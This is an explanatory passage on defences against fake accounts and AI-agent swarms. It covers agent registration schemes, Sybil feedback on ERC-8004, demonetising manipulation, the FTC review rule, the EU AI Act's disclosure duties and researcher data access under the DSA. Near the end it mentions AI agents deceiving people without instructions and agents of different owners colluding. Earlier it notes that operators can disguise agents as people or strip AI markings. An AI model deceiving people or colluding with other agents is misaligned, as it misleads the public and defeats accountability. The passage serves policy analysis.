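Proof of personhood doesn't work for AI agents, because an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out. Several proposals therefore register the agent and link it to its owner. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a user chooses a name for the agent, specifies the device it runs on, creates its cryptographic keys and signs this information. A provider checks that the signatures are valid and the name is unique, then stores the record. Other agents can then check that a message comes from the registered agent.

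This stops one agent from impersonating another, but one person can still run many agents under different names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends giving each person only one root credential and linking all their agents to it, so that others can see which agents have the same owner. If one person's ten agents all praised the same shop, they would then count as one customer's opinion. Moltbook's attempt to tie agents to owners through X accounts lacked this protection.

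*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains and recording feedback about them. On the Base blockchain, the study flagged 92.6 per cent of feedback without evidence of a transaction as coming from Sybil accounts. It flagged the same share of feedback that claimed to include proof of payment (713 of 770 records). The agents' owners supplied these claims themselves, and apparently nobody had to verify them. The percentages depend on how the study detected Sybil accounts, but the comparison suggests that a claimed payment doesn't make a review more likely to be honest.

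*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents to register if they take economically significant actions. Each would act through a registered legal entity called an "A-corp", and businesses would have to check its credentials, much as banks check their customers. The other party to a sale would not normally learn who owns the agent, but investigators could find out.

The proposal adds no new checks for people who act for themselves, so an agent can avoid having to show credentials by pretending to be a person. It would then face only the checks that people face now, which gives dishonest operators a strong reason to disguise their agents. Registration can make honest agents accountable, but it stops fake people only if websites can also tell whether an unregistered user is a person, and that again requires personhood credentials.

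### Removing the reward

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose to make manipulation less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread, discount fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish independently audited figures on bot traffic. In the worked example, the American account that lasts 30 days makes a profit of one cent. If the platform withheld half of the account's earnings, the operator would lose 14 cents, even if the platform removed nothing.

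A platform can discount a suspicious play or like on weaker evidence than it needs to suspend an account, because an honest user flagged by mistake loses only a little influence and keeps the account. However, the discount has no effect on operators paid from outside the platform, such as an agency working for a political client, unless it also reduces how many people see their posts.

Platforms may not want to do this, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues therefore suggest that advertising markets and app stores exclude platforms that don't comply. They recognise that governments could use such powers to punish platforms selectively, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation may oppose any rule.

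The proposed "AI Influence Observatory" would be a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. It would not impose penalties, but regulators could use its reports. The observatory could check what AI companies, platforms and governments report if it had access to the underlying records. However, the proposal relies on narrowly defined data that protect privacy, and platforms may be reluctant to share more.

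### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It forbids businesses to create or sell reviews, including AI-written ones, that are attributed to people who don't exist or have no experience of the product. A business that buys such reviews is also liable if it knew or should have known they were fake.

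The rule also prohibits selling or buying fake followers, views and other signs of social media influence that come from bots or false accounts, when they are used to misrepresent someone's importance for a commercial purpose. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. This part of the rule doesn't cover political campaigns with no commercial aim. Under the rule, websites that merely host other people's reviews are generally not liable for them. Older laws can apply to conduct the rule doesn't mention. Smith, for example, was convicted of conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

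Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output as AI-generated in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended parts of the timetable, so the deadline for a particular system depends on the amended text.

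These duties would make an undisclosed AI persona unlawful in many cases, but they don't limit how many accounts an operator may run. They also do little to expose a covert operator, who can ignore the duty to disclose and either remove the markings or use a model that doesn't add them. The Act separately requires providers of some high-risk AI systems to register them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this a first step toward registering agents, but the duty covers only a narrow class of systems.

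The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to society, including risks from inauthentic use or automated exploitation of their services. It doesn't require them to remove every fake account. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) reports a €120 million fine against X for misleading "verified account" signals and for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. X had sold its verification badge to subscribers, so users could mistake a paid feature for an identity check.

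All these laws hold people or companies responsible, because an AI agent is not a legal person. An operator who tells agents to write fake reviews is responsible in much the same way as one who writes a script to do it. Responsibility is less clear when an agent starts deceiving people without instructions, or when agents with different owners collude. A court might then have to decide what each owner should have foreseen, and what the developer of the model should have prevented.

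Someone who has been harmed must also be able to find the owner. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential isn't enough for this, since it hides the holder's identity by design. The A-corp proposal would let investigators identify the owner, which would make lawsuits easier but give up some of the anonymity that personhood credentials protect.

### Researchers' access to data

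The Digital Services Act also gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes how this right took effect in stages. Since 2023, the platforms have had a legal duty to give researchers access to publicly available data. The EU adopted detailed rules for access to non-public data in July 2025, and a portal for applications opened that October.

In practice, researchers often have difficulty getting access to platform data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Each platform sets its own procedures, and some refuse requests by arguing that the research isn't exclusively about systemic risks in the EU. The data researchers receive may also differ from what users see, because platforms decide which formats, account types and past records to include.

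These choices affect the study of collusion because a co-action network built only from public posts may leave out likes and deleted accounts. Researchers who have never seen a platform's internal data may also not know exactly what to request, which makes it easier for the platform to refuse. *Puppets or partners?* therefore proposes a compulsory minimum set of data, including evidence of coordination between accounts. Such records can reveal the political views and friendships of ordinary users, so access would need to be secure, with limits on what researchers may publish.
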